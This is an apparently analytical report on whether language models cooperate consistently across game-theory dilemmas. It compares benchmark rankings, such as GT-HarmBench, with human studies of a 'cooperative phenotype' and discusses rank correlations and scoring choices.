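A player doesn't need to trust the partner to use a good mediator, which cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for anyone who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. If a contract makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting whatever the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the institutions that require less trust did better, though the gap between mediation and contracts is tiny.

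In the stag hunt, cooperating is already the best choice if the partner cooperates, so players need a reason to expect stag more than they need new incentives. A partner's record of hunting stag provides that reason. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model averaged only 3.5 points with contracts, which Tewolde and colleagues suggest may be too complicated for weaker models.

However, trust doesn't explain everything. With reputation, models in the four dilemmas cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet. That makes little sense for a player that rewards cooperation or expects past cooperators to cooperate again. Contrary to theory, reputation also worked better when another round was less likely.

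GPT-4o's willingness to cooperate in one-shot dilemmas without an institution did not help it recognise when an institution had made cooperation safe. It was the only model that still often cooperated in those dilemmas, but it had the lowest average payoff with mediation and with contracts. It often failed to delegate to the mediator, and sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable" after it had worked out which action was better.

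### Telling a model that its partner is similar

Kundu and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only what they told each model about its partner. They gave it a percentage, from 0 to 100, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. The effect depended on the game, partly because the models started from very different cooperation rates.

| | Without a similarity score | With a similarity score |
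|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game** | Recent models rarely contribute | High scores raise contributions, but only in some models |
| **Stag hunt** | Models mostly hunt stag | Low scores make some models hunt stag less |
| **Chicken** | Most models yield about 90% of the time | Almost any score makes most models yield more, usually every time |

A simple rule predicts much of this pattern. Suppose a player believes that each partner will make the same choice as the player with probability s, and will otherwise do what that partner would have done anyway. In the public goods game, the player loses half a point by contributing. But each of the two partners becomes more likely to contribute by s, and each of their contributions gives the player half a point. The expected gain is s − 1/2, so the player gains by contributing if the similarity s is above 50 per cent.

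In chicken, the same rule gives a much lower threshold. With a 10-point penalty for crashing, a selfish driver who expects the other to yield 90 per cent of the time is indifferent between yielding and going straight. If the other driver makes the same choice with probability s, yielding becomes better by 10s points, or one point at a similarity of 10 per cent. Nearly any similarity score should therefore push models from yielding 90 per cent of the time to always yielding.

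At 0 per cent similarity, two models reacted in the opposite way. Gemini 3 Flash yielded only 70 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 never yielded. They seem to have taken zero similarity to mean that the other driver would do the opposite, so going straight was safe. That would also be a reason not to hunt stag, which succeeds only if the partner hunts stag too. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often at scores below 80 per cent than with no score, though still at least half the time.

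The rule fits some models better than others. It also gives a threshold of 50 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemini 3 Flash followed it almost perfectly when it reasoned at length, always defecting below the threshold and always cooperating above it. Longer reasoning therefore made this model more cooperative at high similarity, unlike the models that Li and Shirado tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma at high scores, but neither contributed more than 42 per cent of the time in the three-player public goods game, even though the threshold is the same. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble with more than one partner.

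### Predicting where a change will carry over

Repetition, mediation and contracts raised average payoffs in all four CoopEval dilemmas and in the stag hunt. This is weak evidence of a disposition shared across games, because these institutions gave even selfish players more reason to cooperate. Reasoning did not change the incentives, yet it lowered cooperation in all three games where Li and Shirado measured it. In each of those games, a player has to give something up to cooperate. Theory would predict a drop from anything that makes a model more selfish, but not that its size would differ so much between games. Promises and similarity scores had different effects in different games, and theory accounts for most of those differences, including the crashes in chicken. It also helps explain why contracts work well in a prisoner's dilemma and a partner's record works well in a stag hunt.

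To predict whether an improvement in one game will carry over to another, a developer needs to know why the model improved. A model that cooperates more because it cares more about its partner should also yield more in chicken. But if it has learned to expect good behaviour from others, it may yield less in chicken because it expects the other player to give way. The developer could not detect this risk from a higher cooperation rate in a stag hunt.

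## What people do when they play several games

Researchers have had the same people play several games and correlated their choices to measure how well behavior in one game predicts behavior in another. The results are a useful standard for language models because hardly anyone doubts that some people are more generous than others. If even this disposition produces only modest correlations between games, then modest correlations among models would not prove that the models have no dispositions.

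Consider two games in which players either cooperate or defect, and half of them cooperate in each game. If the correlation between their choices is r, a fraction (1 + r)/2 of those who cooperate in the first game also cooperate in the second. At r = 0.22, a figure that recurs in this research, 61 per cent of those who cooperate in the first game cooperate in the second, compared with 39 per cent of those who defect in the first.

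### The cooperative phenotype

The best-known case for a general trait is *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014). The researchers recruited more than 1,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The games covered dividing money with a stranger, contributing to a shared fund, both roles in a trust game, demands in a bargaining game, an auction and two kinds of punishment. People who gave more in one of the sharing and trust games tended to give more in the others. The researchers called this tendency the "cooperative phenotype", meaning a stable willingness to give something up to benefit someone else. It did not include willingness to punish or behaviour in the auction.

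None of those games was a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, chicken or a battle of the sexes. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) added the prisoner's dilemma and included more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, most of them from a panel that represents the Norwegian population.

In Norway, giving in the dictator game (dividing money with someone who has no say) correlated at 0.22 with contributions to a shared fund. It was 0.31 in the United States, close to the earlier American result, but only 0.12 in Sweden and 0.13 in Austria. Cooperation in the Norwegian prisoner's dilemma fits the idea of a general trait less well, because it correlated at 0.13 with contributions to the fund and at 0.05 with dictator giving. The latter is too small to tell from zero, even with 915 people.

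The evidence on stability over time is better. Norwegians who had given nothing in both the dictator game and the shared fund cooperated about 30 per cent of the time in a new set of games about four months later, compared with about 60 per cent for those who had given everything. The two groups still differed widely, but both were less extreme than before.

### Ten everyday situations

Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, tested 176 people in person, for stakes more than 20 times as high as in the original online study. They presented ten decisions as everyday stories, including versions of all four games in question here:

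- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two cyclists ahead of the pack each decide whether to take the lead, exposed to the wind, or shelter behind the other.
- **Stag hunt.** Two peach sellers each set a high or a low price. Both do best if both set the high price, but a seller whose rival undercuts them sells nothing.
- **Chicken.** Two students share the work on a report, and both get the credit only if they put in enough between them.
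- **Battle of the sexes.** Two friends want to meet but prefer different libraries. If they meet, the one who gets their favourite earns 100 points and the other 30.

Most of the correlations among seven of the decisions were positive. People who gave more to a stranger also tended to trust more, return more, offer more in bargaining, take on more of the report, cooperate in the cycling race and make the choice the researchers counted as prosocial in the library game (presumably going to the friend's favourite library). Punishing a rival and demanding a large share in bargaining were positively correlated with each other but not with the other seven.

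The stag hunt fit neither group. Cooperation in it correlated positively only with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Rostovtseva and colleagues attribute this to the risk of exploitation that cooperators face in both games. A cooperation score based on the other situations would therefore have been little help in predicting who would cooperate in the stag hunt.

Generous people may give way in the library game, but if both friends do so, they miss each other.

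### The sceptical study

Haesevoets and colleagues had 219 students play seven different one-shot games for real money. Their prisoner's dilemma had the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, multiplied by 20. In their stag hunt, which they call an assurance game, each player could keep €10 or pass it on. If both passed it on, each got €30. If only one did, that player got nothing and the other got €20.

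The average correlation between games was 0.22, so behaviour in one game explained about 5 per cent of the variation in another (0.22 squared is 0.048). The table gives the correlations with the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The last column gives the correlation with concern for others, measured by the separate money-dividing task.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Concern for others |
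|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | – | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| **Stag hunt** | 0.10 | – | 0.09 |
| **Public goods: amount contributed** | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| **Commons: amount left for the group** | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| **Dictator game: amount given** | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **Trust game: amount sent** | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| **Ultimatum game: amount offered** | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

The correlation of 0.10 between cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt is not statistically significant. Of the students, 72 per cent cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and 84 per cent in the stag hunt. These rates and the correlation imply that the stag hunt drew cooperation from about 86 per cent of those who had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and about 78 per cent of those who had defected. Knowing someone's choice in the prisoner's dilemma therefore hardly improves a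 prediction of their choice in the stag hunt.

The overall average correlation is low partly because of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of €10 and both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. Nearly everyone offered about half, so there was little variation for choices in the other games to predict. Without the ultimatum game, the average correlation rises to about 0.28.

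### Different motives or noisy choices?

In *Different games for different motives*, Thielmann, Böhm and Hilbig replied that game theory would lead one to expect weak correlations between games, since different games engage different motives. Greed, for example, is a reason to defect in the prisoner's dilemma but to cooperate in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation pays a player the most. They also separated games in which players divide a fixed sum, such as the dictator game, from social dilemmas, in which cooperating increases the total.

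Haesevoets, Van Hiel and Reinders Folmer (2015), in *The Underlying Motives of Different Mixed-Motive Games*, checked this scheme against their data. According to the scheme, the stag hunt and the trust game involve exactly the same motives, yet the two correlated at only 0.30. The prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the commons game also share one set of motives, and their average correlation was 0.36. Some games correlated more strongly with games that have different motives under the scheme than with games that have the same ones. The trust game, for instance, correlated at 0.48 with the public goods game, where greed is supposed to work in the opposite direction.

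The objection about the pattern of correlations is a good one. The objection that the correlations are too small is weaker, because it assumes that choices in two games with the same motives should correlate strongly, even though a single choice is a noisy measure. In *Behavioral Consistency within the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, the same group (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and colleagues) later gave students 16 versions of the prisoner's dilemma that varied the stakes, the inequality between the players and the temptation to defect. They also repeated one version exactly, and choices in the two identical games correlated at only 0.45.

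Another game is unlikely to predict a choice in the prisoner's dilemma much better than a repeat of the same prisoner's dilemma does, so an average correlation of 0.36 among games with the same motives looks fairly high. The 16 versions, which also averaged 0.36, behave almost like repetitions of one game. But noise doesn't fully explain the weak correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. If choices in both games are equally noisy, the correlation between the underlying tendencies is still only about 0.10/0.45, or 0.22.

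A score that adds up many noisy choices is much more reliable than a single choice. For the 16 prisoner's dilemmas, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how reliable a total score is, was 0.90. The same formula gives about 0.66 for seven games with an average correlation of 0.22 between them. A total over several games can therefore be a moderately good measure of a person even when choices in one game poorly predict choices in another.

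### The same incentives in two forms

*Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2020) comes closest to testing the same people on the games in this report. It covers the choices of 114 people in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Each game came in two forms with matching incentives, an ordinary payoff table and a shared fund to which people could contribute between 0 and 20 points. The fund paid out in proportion to contributions for the prisoner's dilemma, at an increasing rate for the stag hunt and at a decreasing rate for chicken.

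The participants made each choice in the payoff tables twice, once without knowing what the other player would do and once after learning that the other would cooperate. The table shows how often they cooperated with a single partner. Mullett and colleagues used contributions to the funds to identify 12 people who mostly maximised their own payoff and 79 who mostly matched what others contributed. The last two columns cover these two groups.

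| | Partner's choice unknown | Partner will cooperate | Payoff maximisers, partner will cooperate | Conditional cooperators, partner will cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 34% | 46% | 8% | 56% |
| **Stag hunt** | 55% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| **Chicken** | 46% | 36% | 8% | 42% |

When people learned that their partner would cooperate, they became much more willing to hunt stag and somewhat less willing to yield in chicken, as theory predicts for players who become more confident in their partner. They also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. That increase needs another explanation, because with these payoffs a player who gives the partner's points a fixed weight would make the same choice whatever the partner did. Some people evidently wanted to return a favour or avoid an unequal result.

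Cooperation rates can be misleading, as the 12 payoff maximisers show. Eleven of them defected in the prisoner's dilemma, 11 defected in chicken and 11 cooperated in the stag hunt. Their cooperation rate was 8 per cent in the first two games and 92 per cent in the third, but nearly all their choices followed the rule that the researchers had inferred from a different task. The exact rates are unreliable because the group is so small.

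Individuals were often inconsistent even when the incentives stayed the same. In 28 per cent of responses, someone contributed the cooperative amount or more to the fund but defected in the matching payoff table, or did the reverse. That figure covers games against three partners who were going to cooperate. It includes people whose contributions fell between the amounts equivalent to defecting and cooperating, and who therefore could not show a clear reversal. Among those who could, the rate was about 37 per cent. Most of the reversals were by people who contributed at least the cooperative amount to the fund and then defected in the table. (The paper's discussion says that the opposite kind was more common, but its own counts do not support that.)

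Despite these reversals, people who contributed more tended to cooperate more in the payoff tables. Contributions predicted choices about equally well whether or not the two tasks had the same incentives. For example, contributions to the stag hunt fund predicted prisoner's dilemma choices about as well as contributions to the prisoner's dilemma fund did. Mullett and colleagues conclude that people have a stable trait of prosociality that influences their strategy in each task.

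That conclusion is plausible but rests mainly on choices people made after learning that their partners would cooperate. Knowing this removes the fear of being let down, which matters most in the stag hunt. When people did not know what their partners would do, contributions predicted their choices much less well, and a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.10 to 0.025. The researchers had less information to predict from here, but they also suspect that people's differing expectations mattered.

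### How far the studies disagree

The two sides disagree mostly about how to describe the data. Reigstad and colleagues call a correlation of 0.22 "quite large" and count it as evidence for a general trait, while Haesevoets and colleagues call an average of 0.22 small and conclude that one game reveals little about another. Both readings are fair, since people who give more in one game tend to give more in others, but predictions of an individual's next choice from a single game will often be wrong.

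The choice of games explains some of the remaining difference. The studies that favour a general trait rely mostly on games in which a player has to give something up for someone else. In the sceptical study, concern for others correlated at about 0.25 with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the dictator game, but at less than 0.1 in the stag hunt and the trust game, where a player mainly needs confidence in the partner. This is roughly what one would expect if goodwill carries over between games but matters less when choices depend mainly on beliefs about the partner. Similarly, among the visitors to the Barcelona festival, the optimists cooperated more than the pessimists in the stag hunt and less in chicken.

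The division has exceptions, however. In the everyday situations, people's choices in the chicken and battle of the sexes stories correlated with their generosity, perhaps because taking on extra work or travelling to a friend's favourite library also means giving something up. In Norway, dictator giving barely predicted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although both are costly. The stag hunt results nearly contradict each other. Among the Belgian students, choices in the stag hunt correlated with choices in four of the other six games but not in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the everyday situations they correlated only with choices in the prisoner's dilemma. People may have seen undercutting a rival's price as ordinary business rather than a betrayal.

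The role of motives may also depend on the number of players. In *An exploration of the motivational basis* (2019), Haesevoets, van Hiel and colleagues found that prosocial motives predicted choices differently from game to game when there were two players, but not in larger groups.

### One model is not a sample of people

These correlations compare people with one another, so each person counts once. Asking one language model the same questions 200 times is therefore not equivalent to testing 200 participants. Suppose a model cooperates in 70 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 70 per cent of stag hunts, with each answer independent of the others. Its cooperation rate is consistent across the two games, but if a researcher pairs up its answers from them, the correlation will be about zero because the answers vary only by chance.

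Pooling the answers of a few models creates the opposite problem. Suppose one model cooperates 90 per cent of the time in both games and another 10 per cent. If a researcher collects 1,000 pairs of answers from each, the correlation across all 2,000 pairs will be 0.64 and will look very precise. But it rests on a comparison of only two models, and any two models would rank the same way in both games half the time by chance. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of each model's cooperation rate more precise but doesn't add models to compare.

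The sample size is therefore the number of models, which is usually small. With 219 people, a correlation of 0.22 is clearly above zero. With 25 models, as in Affonso's battery, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the same correlation would run from about −0.19 to 0.57. Even that interval is too narrow, because models from one developer often share training data and methods and so are not fully independent.

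Models have a large advantage over people as subjects because they can answer the same question many times without remembering their previous answers. Researchers can therefore average away most of the noise that affects a person's single choice. Averaged model results should be compared with the correlation between people's underlying tendencies, which is higher than the average correlation of 0.22 between choices in the sceptical study. If all those choices were as noisy as the ones in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between underlying tendencies would be about 0.5. Some of the games were probably less noisy, so the right figure lies between 0.22 and 0.5. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repetition adds almost nothing and researchers would need to vary the wording, the labels and the order of the options instead.

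The methods from the human studies are easier to apply to language models than the numerical results. Repeating the same game among the others shows how much agreement between choices is possible. Mullett and colleagues told their participants that their partner would cooperate. Telling a model the same thing takes one extra sentence in the prompt and helps to distinguish a model that defects out of selfishness from one that defects because it expects its partner to defect.

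## Do models keep their rank from one game to another?

Checking whether models keep their rank requires the same models to play several games under the same conditions. GT-HarmBench, by Cobben and colleagues, does this by giving fifteen models stories from all six of its games. It reports each model's score in each game but no correlations between the games. The correlations below are new calculations from those rounded scores. Other calculations in this section are also new unless the text credits a study with them.

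The table gives utilitarian accuracy in per cent, with models ordered by prisoner's dilemma score. It leaves out the no-conflict game, where every model scored at least 96. The last two columns are averages over all six games. "By scenario" is the published total, which counts every scenario equally, and "by game" counts every game equally.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Battle of the sexes | Pure coordination | By scenario | By game |
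|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98 | 70 | 92 | 68 | 91 | 87 | 87 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84 | 84 | 87 | 44 | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| **GPT-4o** | 79 | 72 | 88 | 45 | 66 | 76 | 75 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 77 | 79 | 71 | 37 | 73 | 72 | 73 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 75 | 72 | 90 | 66 | 92 | 79 | 82 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 66 | 39 | 89 | 48 | 81 | 67 | 71 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59 | 31 | 91 | 40 | 81 | 63 | 67 |
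| **GPT-5 Nano** | 49 | 64 | 66 | 23 | 85 | 59 | 65 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 44 | 55 | 89 | 54 | 84 | 64 | 71 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 27 | 85 | 36 | 40 | 67 | 48 | 59 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18 | 85 | 91 | 57 | 89 | 63 | 73 |
| **Qwen3 30B** | 13 | 38 | 44 | 28 | 50 | 33 | 45 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 9 | 31 | 79 | 57 | 92 | 46 | 61 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8 | 26 | 87 | 50 | 85 | 46 | 59 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2 | 20 | 54 | 50 | 88 | 35 | 52 |

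### Correlations between the games

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, one ranks the models in each game and takes the difference d between each model's two ranks. Without ties, the correlation for n models is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n).

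Gemini 3 Flash, for example, is 11th in the prisoner's dilemma and shares first place in the stag hunt, which counts as rank 1.5. Its difference is 9.5, and its square is 90.25. The squares for all fifteen models add up to 253.5, so the correlation between the two games is 1 − 1,521/3,360, or 0.55. (The table below includes a small adjustment for ties.)

| | Stag hunt | Chicken | Battle of the sexes | Pure coordination |
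|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| **Stag hunt** | – | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| **Chicken** | – | – | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| **Battle of the sexes** | – | – | – | 0.77 |

The fifteen models form 105 pairs. In the stag hunt, the model with the higher prisoner's dilemma score also scores higher in 74 pairs and scores lower in 28, with 3 ties. In the battle of the sexes, it scores higher in 52 pairs and lower in 50, so the prisoner's dilemma score predicts which model coordinates more often no better than chance.

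The games seem to form two loose groups. Models that do well in the prisoner's dilemma tend to do well in the stag hunt, and models that do well in the battle of the sexes tend to do well in pure coordination, but a high score in one group barely predicts the score in the other. The split roughly matches the distinction between cooperating and coordinating. A model can match its copy in both coordination games by choosing whichever option stands out in the story, which is unrelated to generosity.

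Chicken is related to both groups. Its correlation with the battle of the sexes is 0.62, even though players must match in the battle of the sexes and mostly need to yield in chicken. Model size may partly explain this. GPT-5 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and the two Qwen models are all fairly small and rank in the bottom five in both games.

Fifteen models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. If two rankings were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation further from zero than about 0.52 one time in twenty. The 0.55 between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt barely exceeds that, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.83. Because the table contains ten correlations, one or two could exceed the threshold by chance. Only the 0.77 between the two coordination games is still convincing after allowing for that. A correlation of 0.00 is also compatible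 with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the data rule out nearly perfect agreement between the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, but not moderate agreement.

The six correlations among the four main games average 0.28. That is within the range of 0.22 to 0.5 that seemed plausible for people's underlying tendencies, so there is no good evidence that models are less consistent than people.

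### Models that change places

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 have the same published total score, 63, but their scores on individual games differ widely. Gemini reached mutual cooperation in 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 85 per cent of stag hunts, while GPT-5.2 reached it in 59 per cent and 31 per cent. A buyer who chose by prisoner's dilemma score would pick GPT-5.2, which would be the wrong choice for a task that resembled a stag hunt.

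These scores are for pairs of choices. We can also use the rates of equilibrium play that Cobben and colleagues publish to calculate how often each model made the cooperative choice, as we did for the averages in the section on realistic scenarios.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | Stag hunt: hunts stag | Chicken: yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 76% | 98% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 69% | 44% | 98% |
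| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 32% | 91% | 96% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 44% | 92% | 42% |

GPT-5.2 behaves much like the player in the theory section who cares about its partner but doubts that the partner will cooperate. Such a player cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and yields in chicken, but won't risk hunting stag alone. Gemini 3 Flash looks more like a selfish player with some confidence in others. It defects in the prisoner's dilemma but hunts stag, where cooperating with a cooperator gives the highest payoff. It still yields in chicken, which makes sense if a crash is bad enough that a selfish player wouldn't accept even a small chance of one.

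Qwen3 8B ties for first in cooperation in the stag hunt and ranks last in chicken. This makes it the model closest to the optimists in the Barcelona experiment, who cooperated in the stag hunt and went straight in chicken.

These are guesses about why the models chose as they did, since nobody asked them what they expected the other side to do. The stories also differ from game to game in ways unrelated to payoffs. But the guesses illustrate how a model with a stable disposition could still lose its rank, as the theory predicts when models differ in both goodwill and expectations.

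Claude Opus 4.5 offers the strongest evidence that cooperation is a general trait. It comes first in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the battle of the sexes and third in pure coordination, but seventh in the stag hunt, behind both Llama models and Qwen3 8B. Grok 4.1 Fast comes last in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt but fifth in pure coordination.

Cobben and colleagues note that models that defect in the prisoner's dilemma tend somewhat to defect in chicken too, and take this as a sign that models weigh individual and collective outcomes differently. The correlation of 0.46 is compatible with such a tendency. DeepSeek V3.2 is a clear exception, cooperating 8 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 87 per cent in chicken.

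### How much the correlations can bear

Several of the fifteen models share a developer, so they are not fully independent. A crude way to correct for this is to average the scores within each developer and correlate the averages across the seven developers. The correlation then rises to 0.86 between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt and to 0.79 between chicken and the battle of the sexes, and it stays at about zero between the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. The pattern therefore holds even when OpenAI's five models count as one. But with only seven cases the estimates are much less precise, and a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from chance.

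The scores describe what happens when a model plays its copy, which is not the same as the model's disposition. When the models are ranked by their own rates of cooperative choices instead, the correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt falls from 0.55 to 0.46, that between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken from 0.46 to 0.37, and that between the stag hunt and chicken from 0.10 to −0.11. So scoring by pairs did not hide a strong general tendency across these three games, and if anything it made the models look slightly more consistent.

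In the battle of the sexes the objection is much more serious. Two copies of a model match when exactly one of them chooses its own preferred option. If each does so independently with probability p, whichever role it plays, they match with probability 2p(1 − p). A score of 40 per cent therefore fits both a model that chooses its own preferred option 28 per cent of the time and one that does so 72 per cent of the time. Because these two models would have the same rank, correlations with this column can't show whether generous models give way more.

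A model's rank also depends heavily on its partner. When Cobben and colleagues kept the models' choices the same but recombined them into mixed pairs, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points in the battle of the sexes and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 9. GPT-5.2 rose from a tie for eleventh place to first, with about 62 per cent to Claude's 59.

Noise is a weaker objection for models than for people, who usually make each choice once. Cobben and colleagues ran thirteen of the models five times on a subset of the scenarios, and on average 92 per cent of the outcomes matched the most common one for that scenario. The battle of the sexes was among the noisiest games, with scores that typically varied by 5 or 6 points between runs of 50 scenarios. Over the full 141 scenarios, the variation would be about 3 points, compared with a spread of 13 points between the models. Random variation would account for roughly 7 per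 cent of the variance between models, which would shrink a strong correlation slightly but not reduce it to zero.

The ranking in chicken calls for more caution because nine models, more than half of those ranked, score between 87 and 92. Their order depends on differences of a point or two.

Some errors raise the correlations, making the games look more closely related than they are. An answer that the software can't read as a choice counts as a failure in every game. Qwen3 30B gave many such answers, and its total rises from 33 to 43 without the scenarios that contain them. Leaving out Qwen3 30B lowers the correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt from 0.55 to 0.47, which chance could easily produce. Leaving out Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B instead would raise it to 0.87. There is no good reason to leave those two out, but a correlation that changes this much when one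 or two models are removed is only tentative evidence.

### A total depends on the mix of games

Llama 3.2 3B leads Gemini 3 Flash by 72 to 63 in the published total, but they tie at 73 if each game counts equally. The lead disappears because the prisoner's dilemma makes up 32 per cent of the scenarios but only one sixth of the games, so it counts for less under equal weighting.

Llama leads Gemini in only one of the six games, the prisoner's dilemma, by 59 points. It trails by 20 points in both chicken and the battle of the sexes, by 16 in pure coordination and by 6 in the stag hunt, and the two tie in the no-conflict game. If the other five games share the remaining weight equally, Llama leads overall when the prisoner's dilemma counts for more than about 17 per cent. Without that game, Gemini leads by 84 to 72.

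The published weights depend on how many catalogued risks GPT-5.1 classed as a possible fit for each game and how many of the stories it wrote passed its own filter. They don't reflect a judgement about which games matter most. The battle of the sexes has only 141 scenarios because few risks seemed to fit it. Someone who expects an agent to spend its time negotiating technical standards would want quite different weights.

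The ranking also depends somewhat on the scoring rule. When Cobben and colleagues judge outcomes by the worse-off player's payoff and weight the games equally, Gemini 3 Flash leads Llama 3.2 3B by 74 to 72. To test how much their totals depend on the numerical payoffs, which GPT-5.1 made up, they redrew those numbers many times while keeping their order. Scores fell by 8 points on average, with the entire drop coming from chicken, but no model moved more than two places. The ranking by published total is therefore fairly robust to changes in the payoffs, but much less robust to the choice of games.

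Claude Opus 4.5 comes first and Qwen3 30B last under both weightings. Totals are most misleading for the models in the middle, which reach similar totals with different results in the individual games.

### Two studies with different rankings

A model's rank can also change between two studies that are both meant to measure cooperation. In Affonso's battery, Gemini 3 Pro cooperates 56 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. In GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, Gemini 3 Pro reaches mutual cooperation in 9 per cent of cases and GPT-5 Nano in 49 per cent. For the seven models that appear in both studies, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.36, far too low to mean much with so few models. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first in both. Without it and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation among the other five is −0.5.

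The two designs differ in almost every respect that earlier sections found to matter:

| | Affonso | Cobben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Rounds** | Usually ten, announced in advance | One |
| **Presentation** | Points and neutral letters | A story, with no numbers |
| **Partner** | Programs, and other models for some | A copy, which the prompt does not mention |
| **Games in the score** | Ten, including shared-fund games | Prisoner's dilemma only |
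| **What counts** | Each cooperative choice | Both sides cooperating |
| **People outside the game** | None | Often patients, voters or civilians |

The different measures of cooperation don't explain why the rankings conflict, because the seven models keep the same order in GT-HarmBench when ranked by individual choices. GT-HarmBench also includes one-shot prisoner's dilemmas presented as bare numbers, which help examine the remaining differences because they have a single round, like the stories, and a plain format, like Affonso's games. The table's first two columns show how often both sides cooperated, and the last shows the share of cooperative choices.

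| | Story, one round | Bare numbers, one round | Points, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 0% | 70% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84% | 8% | 20% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 49% | 0% | 1.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 0% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 9% | not tested | 56% |

Hardly any of these models cooperate when they see only the payoffs and play a single round. Adding a story makes the GPT-5 models cooperate fairly often, but repeating the game barely affects them. Gemini 3 Flash shows the opposite pattern, and the Claude models respond to both changes. The two rankings therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, because one mostly reflects how a model responds to a story and the other how it responds to further rounds with the same partner.

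Affonso's round-by-round figures fit this reading. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and never in the tenth, when, as in a one-shot game, there were no later rounds to consider. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2 per cent of first rounds, so its low rate can't be a response to uncooperative partners.

This explanation rests on a comparison across studies that also differ in their mix of games and partners. A proper test would run the same seven models on GT-HarmBench's stories over ten rounds, a combination missing from these studies. If the explanation is right, Gemini 3 Pro should cooperate much more than it did in a single round, and GPT-5 Nano should cooperate about as much as it did before.

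### Looking for a common factor

Psychologists often use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many measures. If models had a general trait of cooperativeness, their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken and perhaps the trust games should reflect one strong factor.

The common factors in Affonso's study come from principal component analysis, a close relative of this method. The strongest factor explains about a quarter of the variation between models, well above the roughly 8 per cent expected from random numbers with 25 models and five measures for each of 38 games.

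However, the analysis doesn't test for a cooperative trait. Its five measures are how random a model's choices were, how consistent they were, what it did in the first round, how much it changed at the end and how often it made its most common choice. Several of these measure nearly the same thing within a game, which alone would raise the first factor. A model that always defects and one that always cooperates differ only on the first-round measure.

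It is also doubtful that the first factor measures sociability, because the figure's caption calls it "overall behavioural intensity" as well. Repeating the analysis with each game's cooperation rates would be much more informative, though 25 models would give only a rough answer.

### What to report instead

A profile gives a model's results separately for each game, partner and way of presenting the game. GT-HarmBench's tables contain most of what a profile needs. The profile of Gemini 3 Flash below shows the percentage of plays that reached the best joint outcome. The figures for other partners and for games presented as bare numbers are the first-column scores plus the published changes.

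| | Story, with a copy | Story, with other models | Bare numbers, with a copy | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 18 | 23 | 0 | ±2 |
| **Stag hunt** | 85 | 63 | 88 | ±3 |
| **Chicken** | 91 | 83 | 93 | ±1 |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 57 | 54 | 28 | ±4 |
| **Pure coordination** | 89 | 79 | 100 | ±2 |

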